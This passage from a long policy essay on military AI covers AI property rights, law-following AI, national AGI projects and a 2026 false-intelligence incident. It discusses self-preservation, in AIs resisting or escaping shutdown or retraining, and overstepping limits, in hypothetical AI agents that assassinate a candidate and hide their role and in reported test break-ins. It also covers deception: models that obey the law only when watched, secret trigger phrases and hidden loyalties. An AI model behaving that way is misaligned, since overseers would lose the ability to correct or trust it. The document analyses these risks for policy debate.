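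The second piece of advice is meant to prevent AIs from honouring one another's property while ignoring everyone else's. European settlers in North America did something similar when they kept careful land titles among themselves while taking land from the people already living there. Common institutions would make this harder, because an AI that helped to strip people of their rights would weaken the courts that protected its own. But this restrains an AI only while it needs the courts, and an AI that could defeat all the others would not need them.

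Katja Grace, who also writes about the future of AI, replied that shared values would in principle be far better than trade. Trading with the world economy is good, but it would be better still if everyone in it wanted above all to please you. Grace still expected law to get more attention, and thought it should, because outsiders can't check what a superhuman mind values. If they don't know how a clever agent would act on a given set of values, they can't easily tell whether it has them. They can much more easily tell whether it has broken a simple rule.

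Grace pointed out that societies already treat organisations this way. A firm that sets out to make cheap red paint may find a clever method that pollutes the water. So people restrict companies with laws, since it is hard to find out even whether a company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, and practically impossible to find out whether its toilet-break policy is the best one for humanity.

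Grace made an exception for an AI so powerful that nobody except its programmer has any influence, in which case values may matter most. That exception covers Bostrom's fast scenario, in which the first AI outpaces every rival. Military secrecy also weakens the argument that rule-following is easier to check than values, because outsiders who cannot inspect a classified system's values will also have trouble seeing whether it follows the rules.

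### Giving AIs something to lose

Hanson's robots own things and settle disputes by law, but under present law AIs are themselves property. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this pushes people and AIs towards war. A company may switch off or retrain its AI whenever it likes, and often will, because an AI that shares 80% of its owner's goals is worth much more than one that shares 40%. Once switched off or retrained, the less useful AI would achieve almost none of its original goals, so it has a reason to escape or resist. That gives the company and the state a reason to crush it, and each side does best to strike first and hard.

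Suppose each side gets 3 if neither attacks. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both attack and get 1, although both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein reject several obvious solutions. Threatening the AI with punishment would add little deterrence, because it already expects to be switched off. A legal right not to be switched off would not reassure it, because people could not credibly promise to honour the right as AIs grew stronger. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be worthless, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue.

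They propose instead that AIs should be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue those who damage it, as corporations can. An AI might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. If either side cheated, a court could enforce the bargain. Each deal is small, but both sides gain from it and can keep making more, whereas they can fight a war of destruction only once.

Suppose that each round of trade adds t to what a side gets from peace, and that p is the chance of a further round after each one. Peace is then worth

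3 + t + pt + p²t + … = 3 + t/(1 − p).

If t is 0.5 and p is 0.9, peace is worth 8, more than the 5 from a surprise attack. If p falls to 0.5, peace is worth only 4, and a surprise attack is again the better choice. Trade therefore makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. Even when p is high, a side that expects an attack does better to attack too.

The argument applies only to moderately powerful AIs. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Salib conceded that an AI with nothing to fear from people is not in a prisoner's dilemma, because it does better by attacking them than by leaving them alone. Filan asked whether reputation could replace legal rights, since it keeps most everyday dealings honest. Salib answered that reputation works best in small communities where people deal with one another repeatedly. Reputation also does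 little for an AI whose owner can legally empty its account.

People must also have something AIs want to buy. Salib and Goldstein expect that they will, even if AIs become better at every valuable task, because an AI whose time is valuable can gain by leaving less important jobs to people. This principle, called comparative advantage, implies that there will be some trade, but not that people will earn enough to live on. Hanson himself observed that after cars arrived, most horses could not earn the cost of their upkeep. Unlike horses, people own property, but this helps them only if AIs respect it.

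An armed force is less likely than almost any other owner to grant an AI these rights. It wants a system that fights when ordered, and a system free to choose its customers could sell to the enemy. War also reduces p, because each side may expect the other to destroy it soon. Weapons increase the gain from a surprise attack. By Salib and Goldstein's reasoning, then, a weapons-oriented AI would be especially dangerous whatever its character, because its owner has given it the means to attack and no stake in peace. Military purpose therefore still matters, though for a different reason from the one Turchin and Denkenberger gave.

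The comparison with human affairs is also less comforting in this case. Trade may be why economically interdependent countries fight less often, as Salib and Goldstein suggest, but Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners.

### What the law of war allows an army to destroy

Even if AIs could own property and sue, Hanson's argument would fit war badly. In a peaceful city, a burglar, the victim and the police all recognise the same law, and the police can enforce it. States also share a law of war, but no police force can impose it on two opposing armies. States enforce it mainly against their own troops and against enemies they have captured or defeated, usually after the damage is done.

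An AI that obeyed this law perfectly could still destroy a great deal of property. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid armies to destroy or seize enemy property unless "imperatively demanded by the necessities of war", an exception lawyers call military necessity. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic, retreating through the Norwegian province of Finnmark, drove out most of the inhabitants and burned their houses so that the Soviet army would find no shelter. The Soviets did not pursue him far, so the destruction proved needless. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg nevertheless cleared Rendulic on this charge, while convicting him of other crimes. It held that he could honestly have judged the destruction necessary from what he knew at the time.

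A military AI could burn the same houses without breaking the same rule. The rule is also hard to apply to a machine, because the judges asked what a man honestly believed, and an AI's belief would come from a forecast. A system that tended to overestimate the enemy would keep classifying destruction as necessary, and its owners might have little reason to correct the error if it favoured their side.

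The law protects people more firmly than buildings. Military necessity does not permit an army to deliberately attack civilians or kill prisoners, however useful that might be. But people who planned to live off their property in a world of much stronger machines would also need that property to be secure.

Hanson could reply that his institutions are meant to prevent war, and that states can use commitments and monitoring to avoid it. That is reasonable advice to governments, but it doesn't protect anyone from an AI that a government has already sent to war.

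### An AI that refuses unlawful orders

The law could still restrain a military AI if its makers built obedience to law into it. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose this for AI agents, which they define as systems that can do anything a person can do in front of a computer, as competently as a human expert. A law-following agent would serve its user loyally but refuse to break the law, whether the user ordered it to or a crime was a convenient way to carry out a lawful order.

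They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would do its master more harm than good, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. Henchmen would be especially dangerous in government. Someone who wants to become a dictator currently needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Replacing them with henchmen would remove that obstacle.

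In their military example, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate the opposing candidate. The agents look up the candidate's travel plans, hack a self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, killing everyone on board. They also imitate the coding style of foreign hackers to hide their part in it. Human soldiers would have a legal duty to disobey the order and would fear prison if they obeyed, but these agents have neither reason to refuse.

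A law-following model would have to recognise the order as murder, even if it arrived in pieces that looked harmless, and then refuse its commander-in-chief. This case is easy once the model knows the purpose, because no reading of the law allows the killing. It would be harder to decide whether to disable a power station that supplies both an air-defence radar and a hospital. The law of war gives no figure for "excessive" harm to civilians, so the model would have to make a judgement that good lawyers might disagree about.

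O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that in doubtful cases a model might predict how a court would rule, without counting on bribing the judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon. They admit that this method fails for many of the rules that bind the executive branch, because disputes about them seldom reach a court. This is often true of wartime orders. In the United States, the president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and so might declare an order lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a model could be required to refuse such an order anyway.

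This kind of refusal is narrower than what Yudkowsky wanted to celebrate. Soldiers must refuse to shoot prisoners, but the law does not generally expect them to judge whether their country should be at war. A law-following AI would therefore fight in an unjust war as long as its orders were lawful, while Yudkowsky's mature AI might refuse. But the narrower scope would make the proposal easier for an army to accept. Armies already teach soldiers when to disobey, so they could reward the same refusals in a model instead of punishing them.

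The proposal also differs from Salib and Goldstein's in giving AIs legal duties without rights. Salib and Goldstein think duties alone have no deterrent effect. O'Keefe and colleagues don't rely on deterrence, because they want developers to train the refusal into the model. If that training works, the model doesn't need a stake in keeping the peace, but if it fails, the model may have neither the disposition to obey the law nor any reason to. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that developers cannot yet make an AI reliably follow any set of constraints, and that current training may produce lawbreakers even when everyone involved wants law-abiding ones.

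*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines both halves of the plan, which are giving AI legal duties and training it to obey the law. Spanish law already recognises certain entities without legal personality, which makes it less strange to give duties to something that is not a person. It is more doubtful that training can make a model's obedience last. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a model might obey the law only when it is being watched, or might stop obeying when given a secret phrase. A commander could well want such a phrase for emergencies, and an inspector might never find it.

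Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) gives several reasons to train a model on law rather than ethics. Democratic legislatures have more right to set limits than a company's engineers do. Laws also come from known sources, their prohibitions tend to be clearer than moral principles, and courts can settle what they mean. These reasons are good in a peaceful democracy but weaker for an army at war, whose disputes rarely reach a judge in time. The first reason also fails in a dictatorship, where a law-following AI would enforce the dictator's laws.

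The scholars disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain private companies' AIs. But Lawfare reports that few disputed that liability would deter a government's AI less than a human official. Unlike an official, an AI need not fear prison or disgrace, and legal immunities often protect the government itself. This is the main argument for testing a government's AI before it goes into service instead of suing afterwards.

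O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress could release money for government AI agents only after the agents pass such a test. They insist on this only for the government's most coercive domestic powers, namely surveillance, investigation, prosecution, law enforcement and prisons. The longer article also lists the military and intelligence services among the areas where abuse is likely. It concedes that foreign competitors may adopt AI agents without such qualms and pressure the United States to keep up.

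The proposal would therefore protect citizens from their own army better than it would protect foreigners. A law-following AI could discard every unlawful plan and then choose the remaining one with the highest military value, V, without subtracting anything for harm to outsiders, as the formula V − wH does. It would refuse to kill the opposition candidate, but it might burn a province like Finnmark if it judged that the war required doing so.

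## The case for a government or military project

People who want a state to build general AI first usually assume that somebody will build it soon anyway. They think a government is the least bad builder because it has no product to sell, so it is free to stop when a test looks worrying. It also has counter-intelligence services to keep thieves away, and voters can dismiss a government but not the head of a company.

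Proposals for a government project differ on what it should build. A 2003 plan would have kept powerful learning machines away from armies altogether, while most proposals since 2024 aim to beat China and treat the system largely as a weapon.

### Hibbard's public monopoly

Yudkowsky used to challenge supporters of AI regulation to name one specific, enforceable rule that would make a good outcome more likely. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed one in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003). Any machine that learns and can perform at least N mathematical operations a second (he guessed that N might be 10¹⁵) must start with human happiness as its only goal. Experts on human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the machine would learn to do whatever made that program report more happiness.

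Under the strict version of his plan, only a government project could build such machines, with case-by-case exemptions for harmless uses. Companies could join as contractors, and the project could run competing designs, as the Manhattan Project did with its two types of atomic bomb. The national academies of science and engineering would oversee a review of every design. Powerful chips sold to anyone else would detect when they were part of a large cluster working on one problem, and would stop unless they held an inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers, since an ambitious project needs many experts, who tend to quarrel. Treaties would forbid armies from using learning machines above the limit, and international bodies like the nuclear inspectorate would coordinate inspections. A looser version would also license private projects and place inspectors in their design teams.

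The public would therefore own the machine, and its purpose would be human happiness. Hibbard relied mainly on voters to stop it from serving only the officials in charge. He thought that a wealthy and powerful institution would create the first such AI and that the AI's values would reflect the institution's. In his view, the only safe institution was a democratic government under pressure from a public movement like the one for consumer protection, so he concluded that the public should pay for the AI. Fish later started from much the same premise, that whoever pays for an AI decides what it is for, but concluded that the first one would be a weapon.

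His number is now too low. A single Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so his law would treat one chip as a dangerous machine. The goal has a worse flaw, because a machine designed to seek signs of happiness could drug people or point its cameras at pictures of smiling faces. But he was right that the leading systems would come from huge facilities that are hard to hide, and a government could keep the institutions he proposed while giving the machine a better goal.

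Hibbard admitted that countries without such a law were "a disturbing problem". He hoped that democracies, being richer, would finish first, and observed that other kinds of government were gradually disappearing. China is now a leading AI power and still a one-party state, so his hope looks much weaker than it did in 2003.

### McGinnis's research grants

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that bans and heavy regulation would help the worst governments, because law-abiding countries would stop developing AI while others carried on. He thought that states want AI for military advantage and would give it up only if they could check that others had done the same. Inspectors already struggled to do this with nuclear weapons, even though those need large plants and a few known technologies. General AI could be built in many ways, and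 he thought the research could be done in a garage.

He wanted the United States to fund "friendly AI" the way it funds medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and included safeguards. He rejected detailed rules, and doubted that a prize would work, because the government could not define a safe AI clearly enough to say who had made one. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. Its systems would help people judge the dangers of other new technologies, and might help contain less friendly AIs.

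McGinnis doesn't say who would own these systems, but American universities usually keep the rights to what they invent with such grants. No commander would be in charge of them, and scientists would choose among many separate projects. That is a reasonable protection for the civilian side of the plan. But the army would keep developing AI weapons at the same time, and he offers much less protection on that side. He says the United States would have strong incentives to keep its military AI from turning on people, and that advanced industrial countries deserve more trust than others. He also concedes that developers who bred AIs by having each version defeat the last might produce one with a will to power. An army that trains its systems in simulated battles would do something similar.

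The growth of the AI industry has weakened his case against a ban, because the most capable models now need data centres that cost billions of dollars, and inspectors can find those much more easily than a garage. It has also weakened his alternative. He wanted friendly AI to keep a head start in computing power, which a modest grant programme could no longer buy.

### A national project to beat China

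In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members voted for. The Commission defined AGI partly as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence than to general AI.

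The Commission proposed that Congress let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before any others. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted that the Commission gave no specific funding plans. The Commission's recommendation also doesn't settle who would own the finished system, require safety tests or limit how the government could use it.

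Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly on OpenAI's alignment staff, had made a much fuller case that June in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner called this a prediction and not a recommendation, though he also called such a project the only sane option.

He compared the arrangement to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing, and didn't expect soldiers to run the laboratories. He imagined AI companies and cloud providers "voluntarily" joining a venture with the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars. The first aim would be defence against hackers, drone swarms and engineered diseases, and the government would keep military uses to itself. Companies could sell civilian versions once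 the danger had passed, as Boeing turned its work on bombers into the 707 airliner.

The need for money is no longer a strong reason to involve the state. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports Aschenbrenner's estimate that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of American GDP at their peak. The same share of GDP today would be about $100 billion a year, roughly what investors had committed to Stargate, a private data-centre project.

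Aschenbrenner based his argument more on safety. He thought that rival companies might rush through the period when AIs start to improve AIs, whereas a single project with a long lead could use some of that lead to proceed carefully. He imagined officials with ambiguous test results deciding whether to delay the next system by three months, just as spies report that China has stolen the current one. He was not confident that a government would decide well, but he expected start-ups to do worse.

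Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this argument in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They agree that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but think regulation could achieve some of the same reduction. A merger would also remove rivals' reasons to scrutinise one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and it could prompt China to speed up. If the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, it might find a pause politically impossible even with a comfortable lead.

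### Would a single project be harder to rob?

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Aschenbrenner argued that no company could protect its weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service. Protection would require strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and guarded data centres, and he thought only the state could provide all three. If China could steal the model as soon as it was trained, neither an American lead nor American safety measures would matter much.

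*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI laboratories, but warns that a national project would also be hard to set up and secure. The Manhattan Project, one model for such a project, was not secure. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at its Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of it.

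Merging the companies would leave fewer security systems to defend and would bring in government expertise. But Forethought points out that the merged project would be a more tempting target and might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew large enough, its staff and buildings could give spies more ways in than several smaller companies would. Hadshar and Davidson suspect that the government could secure several companies, or require them to secure themselves, though they admit they aren't experts. The danger of theft is therefore a good argument for government protection but a weaker one for a single government project.

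### Who would restrain the government?

Aschenbrenner's political argument was that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He thought the head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. American armed forces could already seize power, but a constitution, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained them. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, quotes Aschenbrenner's claim that American checks and balances "have held for over 200 years". AI companies have nothing comparable. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to dismiss its chief executive, but when the board did so in 2023, he was back within days.

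That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because it predates the "AI henchmen" that O'Keefe and colleagues fear. Aschenbrenner himself says that a chief executive planning a coup would not need the company's employees, because AIs would already have replaced most of them. A president would not need soldiers and officials either if AIs had replaced them.

Forethought describes several ways a single project would make a coup easier. It could keep its best systems to itself, because no competitor would force it to sell them. It would work closely with the president, partly merging two centres of power. It would also remove the outsiders most able to detect a secret loyalty, which is a hidden tendency, trained into a model, to serve a particular person. For example, if three rival laboratories each had an independent 50% chance of detecting such a loyalty, the chance that all three missed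 it would be one in eight. With no rivals, only the project's own staff and the government could find it.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that, if AI improved fast enough, the first project to build AGI would become a world government in practice without anyone planning it.

Supporters can answer that a well-designed project would have limits, and Hadshar and Davidson suggest some themselves. The law could confine the project to the initial training and safety testing of models, and require it to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. It could also bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But a government can repeal these rules, whereas a rival company can compete without the project's permission. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan that would reliably stop a project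 from ignoring its limits once it was powerful enough.

Their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, but they say this is very uncertain. The guess depends partly on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who thought that chance was 50%, and believed a single project would be more willing to pause, could reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship.

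Secrecy makes democratic control harder. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's senior officials. He also wants an alliance like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the bomb against other countries without each other's consent. An ally with a veto would be a real check on a president, who could not dismiss it.

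But the measures that stop spies also stop whistle-blowers. Aschenbrenner wants researchers to be constantly watched and less free to leave. Hibbard expected news of the first intelligent machines to get out because an open society has "lots of whistle blowers", and he found it hard to imagine anyone creating a safe superintelligence in secret. Congress could appoint inspectors with security clearances, but there would be few of them and they would depend heavily on what the project's staff chose to show them. A project like Aschenbrenner's would therefore be less exposed to the public pressure that Hibbard thought essential.

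### The military value of coming first

How much of this risk is worth taking depends on how much a country would gain by being first. Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND gave the Senate a careful answer in March 2025. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the best 1% of human ones. He saw five problems:

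- A "wonder weapon" might suddenly appear, such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not strike back in kind.
- AGI might shift the balance of power more gradually, as armed forces adopted it widely.
- It might teach people without expertise to make dangerous weapons.
- It might act on its own, and in the extreme resist attempts to switch it off.
- The pursuit of it might cause a war, because states would react to what they believed their rivals could do.

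The possibility of a wonder weapon is a strong reason to want to be first. The gradual shift is a much weaker one because, according to Mitre, the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. Government ownership would not solve the other three problems, and an AI that resisted being switched off would be more dangerous if it already controlled weapons.

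Mitre observed that others were developing AGI, and advised officials to understand it, experiment with military uses and prepare for emergencies such as a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead. He did not ask the government to build AGI itself.

Ben Zweibelson, a military theorist, is far more alarmed. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper for Marine Corps University Press, he describes AGI as the ultimate weapon and thinks the first country to have it might gain such an advantage that no arsenal could deter that country. A rival might even consider a nuclear strike shortly before that happened. He argues that a lead of three to six months over China may be too short and that the United States needs one or two years. To get that lead, he wants the government to restrict sensitive technology, impose sanctions and keep critical infrastructure on American soil. But he doesn't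 say who would own the system or who could overrule its commanders, and he warns that it could turn on its makers.

His paper opens with a story that shows how little victory might be worth. OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026, and Western governments adopt a rule that no AGI may harm any human being. The United States then seizes OpenAI's system, which brings a few years of great prosperity. In May 2030 the system persuades American leaders to give it control of the country's defences. China's AGI treats this as a threat, and within hours the two AGIs wreck each other and almost all advanced technology. Neither directly harms a person, but people are left living much as they did in the seventeenth century.

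The story is fiction and isn't evidence that anything like it will happen, but it shows that a rule against harming people would not be enough. Two AIs could follow that rule and still destroy nearly everything people own and depend on. Even so, Zweibelson wants the United States to win the race because he thinks a Chinese victory would be worse.

### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, much as in the story, but no federal seizure has followed. In December 2026 the leading American developers are still separate private companies, though some sell to the Pentagon. Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to darken in 2026 or 2027 and the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, so he could still be right.

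He also called a government project inevitable, which is harder to defend. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* finds his premises about rapid progress and military importance believable, but rejects the conclusion that the state must take over. Forethought argues that it might not, because governments can get much of what they want through contracts and because competition law discourages monopolies. Rising costs could also leave room for more than one developer. If training a system costs $100 billion and the market for it is worth $250 billion, two companies could split the market and each make a $25 billion profit.

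The idea has meanwhile gained support on the American left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Many readers thought he was proposing to rescue the companies with public money. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) explained that he wanted the state to expropriate them. He also objects that the industry is "embedding itself within the Security State". Public ownership would not solve that by itself, because the security services belong to the same state that would own the companies.

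Other writers reject the nuclear comparison behind many of these plans, and Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that it is misdirecting AI policy. One difference is that the government was the atomic bomb's only customer from the start, whereas hundreds of millions of people already use the systems that a national AI project would take over. Hibbard wanted a democratic government to choose the first powerful machine's goals before anyone else could. A government that stepped in now would mostly inherit goals that companies had already trained into their models, and would have to decide which to change.

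## The case that armed forces will not build it and that ordinary military use is the danger

Some people who have studied military technology think armed forces have little reason to build a general AI. They doubt the usual assumption behind plans for a national AI project, that such an AI would be an enormous help in war. Others think it hardly matters who builds one, because armies could cause a catastrophe with the AI they already have.

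### Metal and computing power

In March 2001, members of SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence, discussed how armies would use very intelligent machines. Jimmy Wales expected computers to become so cheap within 20 or 30 years that smarter machinery was bound to matter in war. James Rogers (2001), in *Military applications of SI*, replied that weapons did not need more computing power. He wrote that the most advanced American systems for tracking several targets at once typically ran on chip designs more than ten years old, which could already send commands faster than any machinery could carry them out. Engineers were limited by strength, weight and heat resistance, so most improvements came from better materials and mechanical design.

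Wales had imagined a machine gun that timed its shots to hit enemies and miss friends. Rogers answered that people often can't tell friends from enemies even at arm's length. An enemy might wear your uniform, or wear civilian clothes and hide his gun when you point yours at him. The weapon would also have to decide and re-aim within a few hundredths of a second, while the blast and recoil disturbed its sensors. Rogers wrote that "Humans will still pull the trigger", and expected machines to go on evaluating sensor data and giving advice.

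The point about materials holds for guns and missiles, but not for programs that plan campaigns or break into networks, because they have no physical parts to move. Old chips were good enough only because their tasks were simple. Recognising objects in a photograph takes far more computing power than following a radar track, and AI now does it routinely. Rogers's example of an enemy in civilian clothes is still a hard case, because even a perfect view of him wouldn't reveal the hidden gun.

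JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, told the Pentagon in a 2017 report that general AI was of little near-term relevance to the department. This was a reasonable forecast for the next few years, since ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022. It also gave the Pentagon a reason to leave general AI to others instead of starting a military project.

### What war lacks

Jon Lindsay, who studies how armed forces use information technology, gives a more general reason for doubt in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). He divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, and argues that machine learning automates only prediction. Prediction here means filling in missing information, such as tomorrow's weather or the name of an object in a picture. As prediction gets easier, good data and clear judgments about what people want become more valuable,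 because prediction is of little use without them.

Lindsay uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. A program can give the chance of rain, but the choice also depends on how much you dislike getting wet and how much you dislike carrying things. The example also shows why AI works better in peacetime. Weather stations take the same measurements every day, nobody is trying to mislead the forecaster, and only your own preferences matter. A general who wants to know the chance of an ambush on a road has few comparable cases to learn from, and the enemy is hiding the evidence. Even with a good estimate, the general's government, allies and staff may disagree about how many lives to risk to use the road.

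Companies can rely on courts, contracts and technical standards to keep data consistent and settle disputes, but war breaks out where such institutions are weak or absent. Lindsay also finds it ironic to hope that AI will speed up war, because machine learning works best when what it has learned about changes slowly.

Lindsay's main historical case is the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan of the 1980s to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from its panel on battle-management computing. He argued that the software would have to tell warheads from decoys whose characteristics nobody could know before the attack, and that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions. Military software usually becomes reliable because programmers repair it in the field. In Vietnam, for example, they left debugging notes on the walls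 of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile attack would last only 30 to 90 minutes, which would leave no time for such repairs.

Lindsay therefore expects AI to do best in the most bureaucratic military work, such as logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis, and thinks armies of fully autonomous robots may be impossible. Lindsay also doubts that robots could achieve the political aims of war, because a state that risks only machines has not shown how much it is willing to suffer, so its opponent may not give in.

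But the missile-defence story also shows that a government may pay for something that cannot work. People told Parnas they knew the software was impossible to build, but wanted the project to continue because it might fund good research. Lindsay thinks armed services and contractors have similar reasons to oversell AI today. So the argument is better evidence that a military general AI would work badly than that no army would try to build one.

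### What recent progress has overtaken

The period that JASON called the near term has passed. Companies now sell AI systems so general that their makers argue about whether they are AGI, and the Pentagon wants them. In a January 2026 memo on its AI strategy, the Pentagon promised leading models to all three million of its military and civilian personnel, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

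Lindsay's description of general AI as "still just science fiction" is also out of date. Lindsay said that tasks are harder to automate when they require long chains of reasoning or common sense. GPT-6 Astra can now work alone for hours, though not dependably. Its success at unfamiliar games weakens the claim that AI needs many similar past cases.

The points about deception and disagreement have held up better. Those games did not include an enemy who was lying. Simulated crises can give a model practice, but the enemy in them behaves as the designers imagined. No matter how capable a system is, it can't count tanks that are hidden from every sensor, or settle a dispute between allies about what they are fighting for.

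But human generals have the same difficulties, and a military AI would only have to cope better. The lack of settled judgments isn't reassuring either, because an army that could not agree on its aims might tell the machine to win, as the governments in Lem's novel do. Lindsay gives good reasons to expect general AI to come from companies, which have better data and more stable conditions. Those reasons don't suggest that an army would refuse to adapt it afterwards.

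### The Chinese ship

The people most worried about ordinary military AI can now cite an incident from the spring of 2026, when the United States was at war with Iran. An intelligence report circulating in the American armed forces stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources.

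An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out without checking it. These details come from *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel* (Torres, 2026), which summarizes CNN's account.

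Armed troops prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. According to CNN's account, reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials looked more closely at the report just before the operation, found that AI had helped to produce it, and discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off.

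One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, had no immediate comment. Three senior Democratic senators then asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to let inspectors general investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) adds that they wanted an inquiry into reports that an AI targeting system had used outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, in Iran.

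The account of the ship rests on one news organisation's anonymous sources, and the remark about starting a war is one person's opinion. People have also made a similar mistake without AI. In 1993 American officials wrongly insisted that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of dispute, inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none, and there was no war. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than that search. The added danger from AI depends on whether it makes such errors more common or harder to catch.

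It could do both without being less accurate than people. Suppose analysts write 100,000 reports, 100 of which are seriously wrong, and their superiors catch all but one of those. If AI lets the same analysts write a million reports with the same error rate, 1,000 will be seriously wrong. If the superiors are then so busy that they catch only 90% of the errors, 100 will get through. MINT Research describes a similar warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who expect people facing too much data to approve whatever the machine suggests. CNN's sources said that false statements by AI had caused trouble in the intelligence agencies before, and that younger analysts tended to trust the tools too readily.

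The case also complicates Lindsay's advice, which lists intelligence analysis as a promising use because rules and procedures protect it from the confusion of battle. Here the analyst skipped the checks that this protection depends on, and the AI made a bad guess look like a normal report.

### The Intercept's argument

Sam Biddle argued in The Intercept that the case showed people were worrying about the wrong thing (*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, 2026). He complained that politicians, journalists and the technology industry were fixated on the idea of rogue AI ending humanity, but that few asked the same question about the Department of Defense.

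Much of the alarm that September came from disclosures that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had broken into other companies' networks during internal tests. Observers took the break-ins as signs that computers might develop bad intentions. Biddle compared them to a guided missile that people launch in a test and that veers off course. Biddle also thought that accounts of how a language model could kill everyone were still vague. The ship incident was a definite case in which a model with no intentions of its own, under direct human supervision, had nearly misled one nuclear power into using force against another.

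Biddle is right that a catastrophe does not require a malicious machine. But Biddle also wrote that the incident could have led to human extinction, and that scenario has vague steps too. China would have had to answer the boarding with force, both sides to escalate to nuclear weapons, and the war to kill everyone, including people in countries far from the fighting. One danger also does not make the other less likely. If the Pentagon acts on a chatbot's unchecked guess, people should not trust it with a much more capable system.

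### Losing control of a lesser system

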